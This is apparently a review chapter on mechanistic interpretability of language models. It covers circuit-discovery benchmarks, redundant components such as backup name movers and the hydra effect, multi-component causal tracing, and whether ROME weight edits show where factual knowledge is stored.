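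*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the next round of results. Combining the rankings of four methods raised the performance score for GPT-2 small on the sentences about names from 1.85 to 2.43. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits give the right name a much larger lead than the model does. Another team filtered out unreliable edges and had some of the best distance scores, but it scored 0.45 for Llama on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.14 for averaging over inputs. A method that scored entire paths did very well on GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly on Qwen (0.57).

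Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested the methods on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They looked for the edges through which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model towards a wrong numerical answer. On a performance score capped at 1, averaged edge attribution reached 0.92 to 0.97, simple edge attribution 0.84 to 0.96, and simple node attribution only 0.36 to 0.67. The methods therefore rank in the same order as in *MIB*, on a different task and on models larger than GPT-2.

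### How much a circuit depends on the search

Two searches may find different edges, even if the circuit from one of them scores high. The choice of prompts can affect the result even within one task. Arad and colleagues describe a team that found edges with positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, so the same edge could seem to help or harm the answer. The team drew repeated samples from the data and discarded the edges whose sign was not consistent.

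Larger changes to the question alter the circuit less than this might suggest. Owusu and colleagues compared irrelevant numbers that were too low with ones that were too high. Within each model, the highest-scoring edges overlapped, the scores were distributed almost identically across layers (a correlation above 0.99), and a circuit found with one kind of number worked well for the other. Between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the distribution across layers was again similar, but the most important edges changed, and small circuits transferred less reliably.

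Yao and colleagues compared the circuits for questions about a single fact with those for questions that chain two facts together, such as the capital of a person's home country. The circuit for the chained question included 83 per cent of the nodes in the circuit for its first step, but only 63 per cent of the edges. Head 7.14, from the French example, also appears in the circuit for official currencies, so some of what the search finds for one fact is shared across a family of relations.

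The replacement value changes the result at least as much as the prompts do. In GPT-2 small, the distance score for edge attribution on the sentences about names was 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with average values. This comparison favours the counterfactual values because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate the circuits. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit is for choosing the right name over a random name rather than for producing the right name.

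Yao and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, so their circuit for French includes everything the model needs to complete the sentence. If they had used activations from the counterfactual prompt "The official language of Spain is" instead, the circuit would probably lack most of the relation heads. Both circuits would be valid, but a claim about "the circuit behind a fact" has to state the comparison that defines it.

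### Nodes smaller than heads and MLP blocks

All these searches can only keep or remove edges in the graph. A head usually has several functions, so an edge kept for one of them carries the others too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Skill Path* that circuits found on ordinary text therefore mix in unrelated skills, which checks of the circuit's output cannot reveal. They also object that removing edges one at a time ignores components that work only in combination.

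Chen and colleagues divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts. They write an MLP block's output as the sum of its response to each input alone and a remainder. In the toy model, the remainder is the 2 that appears only when x and h reach the block together. The division is exact only because the remainder contains whatever the other parts leave out. They then build their paths without the remainder. Removing the paths for a skill changed the predicted token in almost every sample, far more often than removing 500 random paths did. The paths clearly matter, but they still omit effects that depend on several inputs at once.

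A more radical alternative replaces the model's own components with learned features, which are directions in activation space that ideally correspond to one concept each. Researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs built this way in 2025. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from a very large set of features, few of which are active on any one token. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and the scaling in layer normalisation at their original values. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the edges don't need the kind of estimate that fails in the toy model. A graph for a factual prompt can have one node for the subject and another for the kind of answer required, whereas the nodes in a graph of components are whole components, such as MLP block 17.

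The graph is still approximate, because the features do not reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. The difference enters the graph as error nodes, which affect the answer but have no interpretation. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also does not show why a head attends where it does. In the circuit for indirect objects, for example, the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend, and such a graph would not show that step.

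A separate part of *MIB* tested whether learned features are better units, using sparse autoencoders, an older method that learns features of a single hidden state. The researchers swapped selected features between two prompts and counted how often the output changed as a simple causal model of the task predicted. For the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B, the average match across layers was 70 per cent with autoencoder features, 82 per cent with the hidden state's ordinary dimensions, and 88 per cent with directions trained for the purpose. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions. The test does not cover the newer graphs, whose features come from a different kind of network.

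## Duplicate routes and interactions between components

Most searches score units one at a time, whatever the units are. Such a score is reliable only if each component's effect does not depend on what the other components are doing. The toy model violated this condition mildly, and two attention heads are enough to violate it completely.

Suppose two heads each output 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component combines their outputs into y. The table compares three ways of combining them. In all three, y is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so changing both heads together always changes y by 4.

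| y is the heads' | Gain from restoring one head | Loss from removing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 |

If two heads' outputs are averaged, removing or restoring one head produces half the full effect. If the maximum is used, one head is enough, so removing the other has no effect, and a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the minimum is used, both heads are needed, and a researcher who only restored heads one at a time would draw the same wrong conclusion.

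With the maximum, a search that removes components one after another, as ACDC does with edges, discards whichever head it tests first, because removing that head changes nothing. It then keeps the other, which has become necessary. The resulting circuit gives the right output but contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing. With the minimum, a search that builds a circuit by restoring one head at a time fails at the first step, because restoring either head alone has no benefit.

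### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers know this problem from the counterfactual view of causation, which these experiments rely on. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) examines what the known difficulties of this view mean for research on neural networks. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would shatter it, so the shattering does not depend counterfactually on either one. Such an effect is overdetermined, and the maximum of two heads has the same structure.

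Preemption occurs when Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The equivalent in a model is a main head that outputs 4 and a backup head that outputs 0 while the main head works and 4 if it fails. Removing either head alone does not change their combined output. Restoring the main head in the corrupted run adds 4, but restoring the backup adds nothing because its clean output is 0. To find the backup, a researcher has to remove the main head first and then search again.

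Mueller expects that removing components one at a time will find the main cause but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates for part of the loss. If it compensates for all of it, the search misses both components, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

Mueller recommends both removing components where they are active and inserting them where they are not. This would find both heads whether the effect depends on their maximum or their minimum, but it would still miss a backup. Ideally, researchers would test every combination of components, but 144 heads alone can form about 10^19 sets of 14, which is too many to test.

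It is less clear how often the problem arises. Researchers can delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance, which suggests that networks are highly redundant. But Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The duplicates that researchers had found were cases of preemption. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect of its own.

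### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found duplicate routes in GPT-2 small. Knocking out all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference on the sentences about Mary and John by 5 per cent, far less than expected. With those heads removed, they searched again for heads that affect the output directly and found that others had taken over. They called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

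In an ordinary run, only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. The last two favour the wrong name. One mainly copies the first "John", and the other seems to follow the subjects of clauses, so it copies the second "John".

The original search found the name movers only because path patching freezes all other heads. The backups could not compensate, so the search measured the name movers' full direct effect. If the researchers had removed the three heads together and let the rest of the model's activations change, they would have seen a loss of 5 per cent and had little reason to examine the heads that normally produce the answer.

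Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. The effect therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

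They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and measured each layer's importance at the last token in two ways. One was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The other was the fall in this logit when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer takes away that contribution and can also disrupt later layers. The fall was smaller for most layers and prompts.

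To find out why, they removed one attention layer and remeasured the direct contributions of all later layers. In their examples, attention in layer 20 contributed much more after this removal, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after the removal.

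If the scaling in the final normalisation stays fixed, the quantities are related by

loss from removing a layer = its direct contribution − compensation

where the compensation is the sum of the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers. In the middle layers, where the effect is strongest, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 3 logits would then cost only about 0.9 when removed. The relation was most regular at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance.

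This figure of 70 per cent combines two responses with different meanings, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with the equation y = x + f. Here x is the output of an attention layer and f is the response of later layers. Suppose x is 4 in the ordinary run:

| Response of later layers | f with x intact | y with x intact | f with x removed | y with x removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
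| Self-repair | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both rows the layer directly contributes 4, and removing it doesn't change the output. With erasure, later layers cancel its contribution in the ordinary run, so the zero change correctly measures its net effect. With self-repair, the layer produces the whole answer in the ordinary run, but the zero change doesn't reflect this.

Later attention supplies more of the compensation when an earlier layer is missing, but by layer 23 almost all of it comes from weaker erasure by the MLP blocks. The share that duplicate heads take over must therefore be smaller than 70 per cent in many layers. The experiment treats a layer's attention as a single node, so it does not show whether the compensating heads perform the same computation as the missing ones.

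Erasure has the same structure as another puzzle that Mueller discusses, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, an attention layer can affect an MLP block, and the block can affect the answer, even though removing the attention layer leaves the answer unchanged. Two edges can therefore each pass a test while the route they form has no effect on the output.

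A circuit can reasonably include components whose removal does not change the answer. Mueller re-examined a circuit of learned features that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A feature in layer 3 promotes the next item, but it had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the outcome instead of the logit difference, and found a chain of earlier features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

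### Several paths through the subject's layers

The backups and the hydra effect concern the last token, where the answer emerges. Hochman and colleagues looked for duplicates earlier in the prompt, at the tokens of the subject. They treated each layer, attention and MLP block together, as one node and asked which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

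Their method rests on two operations:

- **Lock:** Take the subject's state after a chosen layer and feed it unchanged to every higher layer. If the answer stays right, the subject needs no further processing.
- **Isolate:** Choose some layers as a path. The first layer of the path receives the subject's embedding, and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. Every skipped layer receives the state that it has for a different subject.

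Later tokens can attend to the subject in any layer, so they could pick up the fact from a skipped layer if it still held the original subject. Filling the skipped layers with another subject closes this route.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the other subject is Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The search goes as follows:

1. Locking the subject's state at one layer after another shows that layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German". This sets the upper limit of the path.
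2. Feeding the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump fails.
3. Feeding it into layer 4 keeps the answer "German". Layer 4 is the highest layer for which this works, so it becomes the first step.
4. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8.

The search continues until locking the latest layer gives the right answer or the path reaches the limit. Each jump is the longest that works, so removing a layer from the path would require a jump that has already failed. Hochman and colleagues therefore call the path minimal, although a shorter one may exist.

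They then repeated the search without the upper limit to look for an alternative. The table shows averages, and the embedding counts as one step of the path.

| | Llama, minimal path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, minimal path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the path | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

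Almost every fact needed more than one layer, which is consistent with the weak effects of single layers in GPT-2 XL. The share of minimal paths that skipped at least one layer differed between models, at 78.6 per cent in Qwen and 33.1 per cent in Llama. The study's title calls factual retrieval non-contiguous, but this describes only a minority of facts in Llama.

When Hochman and colleagues inserted the path's final state into all higher layers and filled all lower layers with the other subject, Llama still gave the right answer in 55.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 44 per cent. In the remaining cases, later tokens also needed information from earlier layers of the path. In about 15 per cent of all paths, correct information had to leave the subject's tokens as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have computed the answer there.

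The second search found an alternative path for 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. The alternative paths are deeper partly because the search always takes the longest possible jump, so it goes deeper once it has no upper limit.

An alternative path counts if it differs at all from the minimal path, so the two may share layers. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not show how many facts have two routes with no layer in common, which would correspond to two rocks that each break the bottle. On the other hand, the greedy search misses any path that would need a shorter jump at some step, and Hochman and colleagues tried only two upper limits, so they regard their count as a lower bound on the redundancy.

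### Whether the model uses the alternatives

A path that works under intervention may not be used in an ordinary run. In Llama, the subject's state is on average sufficient by layer 4.6, so the fact is already available by the time an ordinary run reaches the deeper layers of an alternative path. Hochman and colleagues make those layers produce the fact by feeding them a much earlier state, which they never receive in an ordinary run. The alternative path may be a backup of the kind found in GPT-2 small, or an ability the model never uses.

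A variant of Hochman and colleagues' experiment suggests that the location of the alternative paths depends partly on how the experiment is done. In this variant, they filled skipped layers with the latest state on the path instead of with another subject. The minimal paths hardly changed. The alternative paths kept nearly the same length but ended later, at layer 17.7 on average in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the wrong subject had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

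To test whether the model ordinarily uses the alternative layers, researchers could measure what those layers contribute while the rest of the model runs normally, as McGrath and colleagues did for the last token. Removing the layers from an ordinary run would not answer this, because if the two routes are duplicates, performance would stay the same whether both are active or one is idle. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses these paths at all, and say the paths may be remnants of training.

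The alternative routes are still good evidence of what the weights can do. Different sets of layers can turn the name "Angela Merkel" into a state from which the rest of the model produces "German". This makes it hard to claim that only one narrow range of layers stores the fact, and it may help explain why causal traces are a poor guide to which layers are best to edit.

### Searching for sets of components

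The experiments so far start from a known component or path and look for its duplicates. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for whole sets of components with a large joint effect. They first measured how far pairs depart from simple addition:

departure(i, j) = effect of i and j together − effect of i alone − effect of j alone

The departure on restoring the two imaginary heads is 0 for the average, −4 for the maximum and 4 for the minimum. It is therefore negative for duplicates and positive for components that depend on each other.

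The measurements used GPT-2 small and, as in the study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, the proportional change in the ratio of pronoun or continuation probabilities. For pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, the departures from additivity plotted by Yan and colleagues range from about −0.0004 to 0.0048. The largest is 4 per cent of the joint effect of the best large set of heads on the same sentences, which is about 0.12. This agrees with the earlier finding that heads in this model work largely independently. For pairs of MLP layers, measured on the sentences about professions, the departures range from about −36.8 to 10.9, compared with a total effect of 112.3 in the earlier study.

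Some of the MLP departures may come from the use of ratios, as with the synergy between neurons in that study. Even if two blocks act independently, they appear to reinforce each other when both raise the ratio, and to interfere when one raises it and the other lowers it. The negative values therefore need not come from duplicates. Measuring the same pairs by logit difference would help distinguish duplicates from effects of using ratios.

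Yan and colleagues turn the choice of a set into a continuous problem. Each component gets a number m between 0 and 1, called a mask, and its output becomes

(1 − m) · its ordinary output + m · its output on the other prompt

A mask of 0 leaves the component alone, and a mask of 1 patches it fully. The search then adjusts all masks together by gradient descent to minimise

1 / (1 + joint effect) + λ₁ · sum of m + λ₂ · sum of m(1 − m)

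The first term falls as the joint effect grows. The second favours small sets, and the third, which is largest at m = 0.5, pushes every mask towards 0 or 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start low and increase, so that the search can compare many combinations before the masks settle near 0 or 1. The search stops when the number of masks above 0.5 falls to the chosen size.

All masks start at 0.5, which helps with duplicates. If the aim is to minimize the maximum of the two heads by patching in their corrupted value of 0, patching either head alone in the clean run doesn't change the maximum. With both masks at 0.5, both heads output 2 and so does the model. Reducing either mask raises that head's output and therefore the model's, so the gradient favors keeping both heads in the set.

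The study compares this search with two older ones. Top-k selection measures each component alone and takes those with the largest effects. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the component that most increases the joint effect of the set. The table shows the results on WinoBias, a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, for sets containing 40 per cent of the heads. The greedy search took too long on the last two models.

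| Model | Effect, top-k | Effect, greedy | Effect, continuous | Minutes, top-k | Minutes, greedy | Minutes, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 1.5 | 68 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 8.2 | 1,002 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.539 | – | 0.576 | 63 | – | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 | – | 2.747 | 27 | – | 5.8 |

The greedy search matched or slightly beat the continuous one in every head experiment where both ran, so the main advantage of the continuous search is speed. Top-k selection comes close to both in the GPT-2 models, as one would expect if heads interact little, but falls far behind in Llama. On a second set of pronoun sentences, top-k had the larger effect in Llama at 10 per cent of the heads (0.450 against 0.366). Its effect then fell steadily to 0.366 as the share of heads grew to 40 per cent, so the effects of heads that looked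 useful alone evidently did not add up.

Sets of heads with nearly the same effect can also differ considerably. When the greedy and continuous searches each selected 20 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small, their sets had effects of 0.116 and 0.115, but only 64 per cent of the heads that appeared in either set appeared in both. A set found by such a search is therefore one of several good answers, much like the paths that Hochman and colleagues found.

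The searches differ much more for individual MLP neurons. With at most 15 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small, top-k selection reached an effect of 141 on the sentences about professions, and the continuous search reached 8,655. The neurons selected by the continuous search are a poor explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour. Their effect is many times larger than that of changing the prompt itself, so they push the model far beyond its response to either prompt. The search maximises the effect, and the largest effects may come from mixtures of activations that no prompt would produce.

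Yan and colleagues also applied the search to 200 facts from CounterFact, patching noisy values into the clean run. In GPT-2 small, the search took about eight minutes, compared with 32 hours for top-k selection, and scored higher at every set size. The size of this advantage can't be interpreted, because they define the outcome as a fall in the probability of the right answer, which cannot exceed 1, but report scores of up to 21,156. The ranking of the methods may still hold. Curiously, at 10 per cent of the neurons, top-k selection, which chooses neurons by their separate effects, scored only 108, while the best of 1,000 random sets scored 239.

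## Editing the weights as a test of where a fact is stored

A claim that certain blocks store a fact is a claim about their weights, which activation patching leaves unchanged. If the middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL store the location of the Space Needle, a suitable change to their weights should make the model place it in another city, however the prompt is worded, without affecting the model's other knowledge. Meng and colleagues ran this test after their causal trace pointed to those blocks. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single matrix in one MLP block to write a false fact into the model, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

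### A matrix as a memory

The second of an MLP block's two matrices, W, multiplies the vector of neuron values k to give the block's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that maps each key k to a value v. In their account, the key represents the subject and the value represents what the model has learned about it. These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.

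An edit has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject, record k at the last subject token in the chosen layer, and take the average, k\*.
2. **Find the value.** They search by gradient descent for a vector v\* that makes "Paris" highly probable when it replaces the block's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
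3. **Change the matrix.** They alter W so that it maps k\* to v\*.

Many matrices would satisfy the third step, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing memory least. Suppose W is already the best least-squares fit to the pairs it stores. Adding a change D then raises the total squared error by the sum of |Dk|² over all the stored keys. Minimising that sum under the condition (W + D)k\* = v\* gives

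D = (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. Nobody knows which keys the layer stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any other key k, the edited block computes

(W + D)k = Wk + g(k) · (v\* − Wk\*), with g(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

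The factor g equals 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for everything else. Suppose a block has two neurons and the edited subject's key is (1, 1). In ordinary text, the two neurons are uncorrelated, and the first has four times the average squared value of the second. Then g is 0.2 for the key (1, 0) and 0.8 for the key (0, 1), whereas both would be 0.5 without C. C therefore shifts the edit toward the neuron that is less active in ordinary text.

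The second step limits what the method can prove about where a fact is stored. The search for v\* runs through all the layers above the edited block and accepts any vector that makes the model output "Paris". The search would work just as well in a block that had never stored anything about Seattle, as long as the block's output at that token can affect the model's answer.

### How well the edits worked

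Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL with 10,000 statements from zsRE, a benchmark of factual questions. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 99.8 per cent of cases, up from 22.2 per cent before editing. ROME also did well on paraphrases, though not as well as two rival editing methods trained on zsRE data. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2 per cent. Meng and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of precision, because damage is most likely to show on similar subjects and zsRE draws its unrelated facts at random.

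Their own dataset, CounterFact, is harder. Its 21,919 records contain false statements to which the unedited model assigns low probability, along with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new object is more probable than the true one after the edit, and the paraphrase score is the same share measured on paraphrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object remains more probable than the new one. All figures are percentages.

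| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND (a trained editor) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

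The methods differ little in efficacy, since ordinary fine-tuning also reaches 100 per cent. ROME stands out because its edits both carry over to paraphrases and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. After the edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics. The paraphrase score is lenient and doesn't show how much weaker the edit is on paraphrases, where the new object led the true one by an average of 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompts.

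A few ROME edits severely damage the model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that China is in Antarctica, its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose fifty-fold. Earlier researchers had traced such collapses to the denominator in the formula for D when a one-token subject opens the prompt. Edits to "Sri Lanka" at the start of a prompt and "Germany" in the middle of one did no comparable harm. Corrected versions of ROME exist.

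### From good edits to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits at the last subject token worked best. At that token, generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, and generalisation was best at the 18th layer, where the trace of MLP blocks had also peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

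The advantage of the last subject token has a simpler explanation, though. The paraphrases in CounterFact keep the subject's exact name, so the key at the end of the name recurs in every wording. A key at a later token depends on the wording, so an edit there should generalise badly. A key at an early token, such as "The" or "Space", is shared with many other names, so an edit there should affect them too. Editing at the last subject token would therefore give the best generalisation and specificity in any model that identifies a subject by its name, wherever the model stores the facts.

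The agreement between the layers where tracing effects peak and the layers where editing works best is more interesting, but it compares two averages. If facts are stored in different layers, and editing works best where a fact is stored, then the best layer to edit should be early for some facts and later for others. Two average curves with the same peak cannot show whether this happens.

### 652 facts in GPT-J

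Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly through the MLP blocks, using a window of five layers. For each layer, they recorded the largest effect at any token as a fraction of the probability lost when noise was added to the subject. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing editing methods used, with clusters of peaks at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

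They then used ROME to write a false object into each fact, separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their measure of success is

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false object. Raising it from 1 to 99 per cent gives a score of 0.99. If a fact's trace shows where the model stores it, edits should score higher at layers where the tracing effect is large.

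At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Edits there went slightly worse for the facts that tracing placed at that layer. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
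| Choice of edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, then, the trace of the individual fact adds a tenth of a percentage point.

Most of the variance behind the 94.7 per cent figure probably comes from the gap between layer 28 and the other tested layers. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except layer 28, the last. The architecture explains the gap, because nothing written at the subject's position in the last MLP block can reach the end of the prompt. The regression is therefore a poor guide to which of the earlier layers is best, and their scores are so close to the maximum that there is little variation for tracing to explain.

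The main result holds despite this objection, because Hase and colleagues also found it in settings with more room for variation. They scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, repeated the study on GPT-2 XL and zsRE, changed the tracing window, and measured the trace at the last subject token alone. They also replaced restoration with a test that sets representations to zero. Tracing did not predict edit success in any of these settings. The results were nearly identical for a subset of facts with sharply concentrated traces, which is evidence against noise in single-fact traces as the main explanation, although noise could account for some of the weakness because a trace's peak moves when the prompt is reworded.

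The strongest evidence against using ROME to test where a fact is stored is that its edits succeed at nearly every layer. An edit at layer 25 succeeds almost as often as one at layer 6, so a successful edit doesn't show which layer stores the fact.

### Editing problems closer to a trace

Tracing restores a true answer, while the standard edit writes in a false one, so tracing might still predict success at some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four alternatives that resemble tracing to varying degrees. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain", and the false answer used in the standard edit is "Sweden".

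| Problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard problem) | Original prompt | Raise "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Original prompt | Raise the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Original prompt | Lower "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | Original prompt | Raise "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Raise "Spain" |

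They combined these problems with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and two versions of fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, one editing a single layer and the other editing five. MEMIT can change many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. The editors that worked on five layers could change exactly the blocks that a trace had restored together.

Averaged over all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success. Of the remaining 41.5 per cent, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference. Tracing was almost no help even for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location would seem most useful.

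The link was clearest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 elsewhere. The noise on the subject seems to be responsible. Results on a clean prompt were similar whether the edit raised "Sweden", "Spain" or the noise-induced answer, so the choice of answer does not explain the link. Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification also gave similar results, so the direction of the change does not explain it either. In Fact Forcing, the edit has to supply information about the subject that noise has destroyed, as a restored activation does in a trace. The link is statistically reliable but has little practical use, because always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than using the traces to choose a layer.

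### Overriding, erasing and locating

Hase and colleagues conclude that a trace shows which activations carry a fact on a given prompt, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They accept that tracing taught researchers something about the last subject token and MLP blocks, but they object to choosing edit layers from traces and to treating successful edits as confirmation of where a fact is stored.

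"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that edits work in the "wrong" layers because an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can outweigh existing contributions without removing them. Suppose the unedited model gives "Seattle" a lead of 5 logits over "Paris", and an edit adds a vector that raises "Paris" by 12. The model now answers "Paris" by a margin of 7, but everything that contributed to "Seattle" is still in the weights. Erasing the fact would require removing those contributions, so that no other prompt or further training could bring the old answer back, and locating it would require identifying the weights that made them. An edit can change the answer without doing either. Even the Fact Erasure problem requires only a lower probability of "Spain" on one prompt, which an editor can achieve by suppressing the answer late in the network.

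Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The first half resembles the proposal by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. Meng and colleagues cited evidence that a transformer tolerates changes in the order of its layers, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. If the order matters, it is surprising that new information can enter the residual stream at almost any depth and still have the desired effect. The search for v\* may explain this, because it fits the new value to whatever the layers above respond to.

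One edit examined by Benz and colleagues looks like an override. They converted the hidden states of GPT-2 XL into vocabulary scores at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first token related to South Africa to enter the ten highest-scoring tokens was "Cape" at layer 39, and three layers later "South" reached the top. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. The model evidently processes the inserted fact differently from the one it learned in training. However, this is a single prompt, and the edit inserts a value optimised to make one answer as probable as possible, which should produce an early, strong signal even if the edit had completely replaced the old association.

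Hochman and colleagues found that the subject must pass through several layers before Llama or Qwen can answer. They suggest another explanation, that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at one of these necessary layers, whether or not the knowledge is stored there. They did not edit any weights to test this. Their explanation would account for why edits work equally well at several early layers, but it fits the late layers less well. In Llama, the subject's state is usually sufficient within the first few layers, whereas ROME still works at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. Unless GPT-J finishes recalling the fact much later than Llama does, an edit at layer 25 cannot be changing a stage on the way to the old answer, and is better explained as overriding that answer.

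A successful edit shows that the chosen matrix, acting at the chosen token, can determine the answer for one subject without much effect on similar ones. Causal tracing cannot show this about the weights. But the edit does not show whether the matrix stored the old fact, or whether that fact is gone.

### Tests that an override should fail

If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer should reappear when the question is asked in another form or the model is trained a little more. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used such tests to argue that localisation does help if it finds the right components. In their view, methods that rank components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing and attribution patching, tend to select those that extract an answer and put it into the required form. Editing these can hide a fact without removing it, so they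 searched instead for the MLP blocks that look the fact up.
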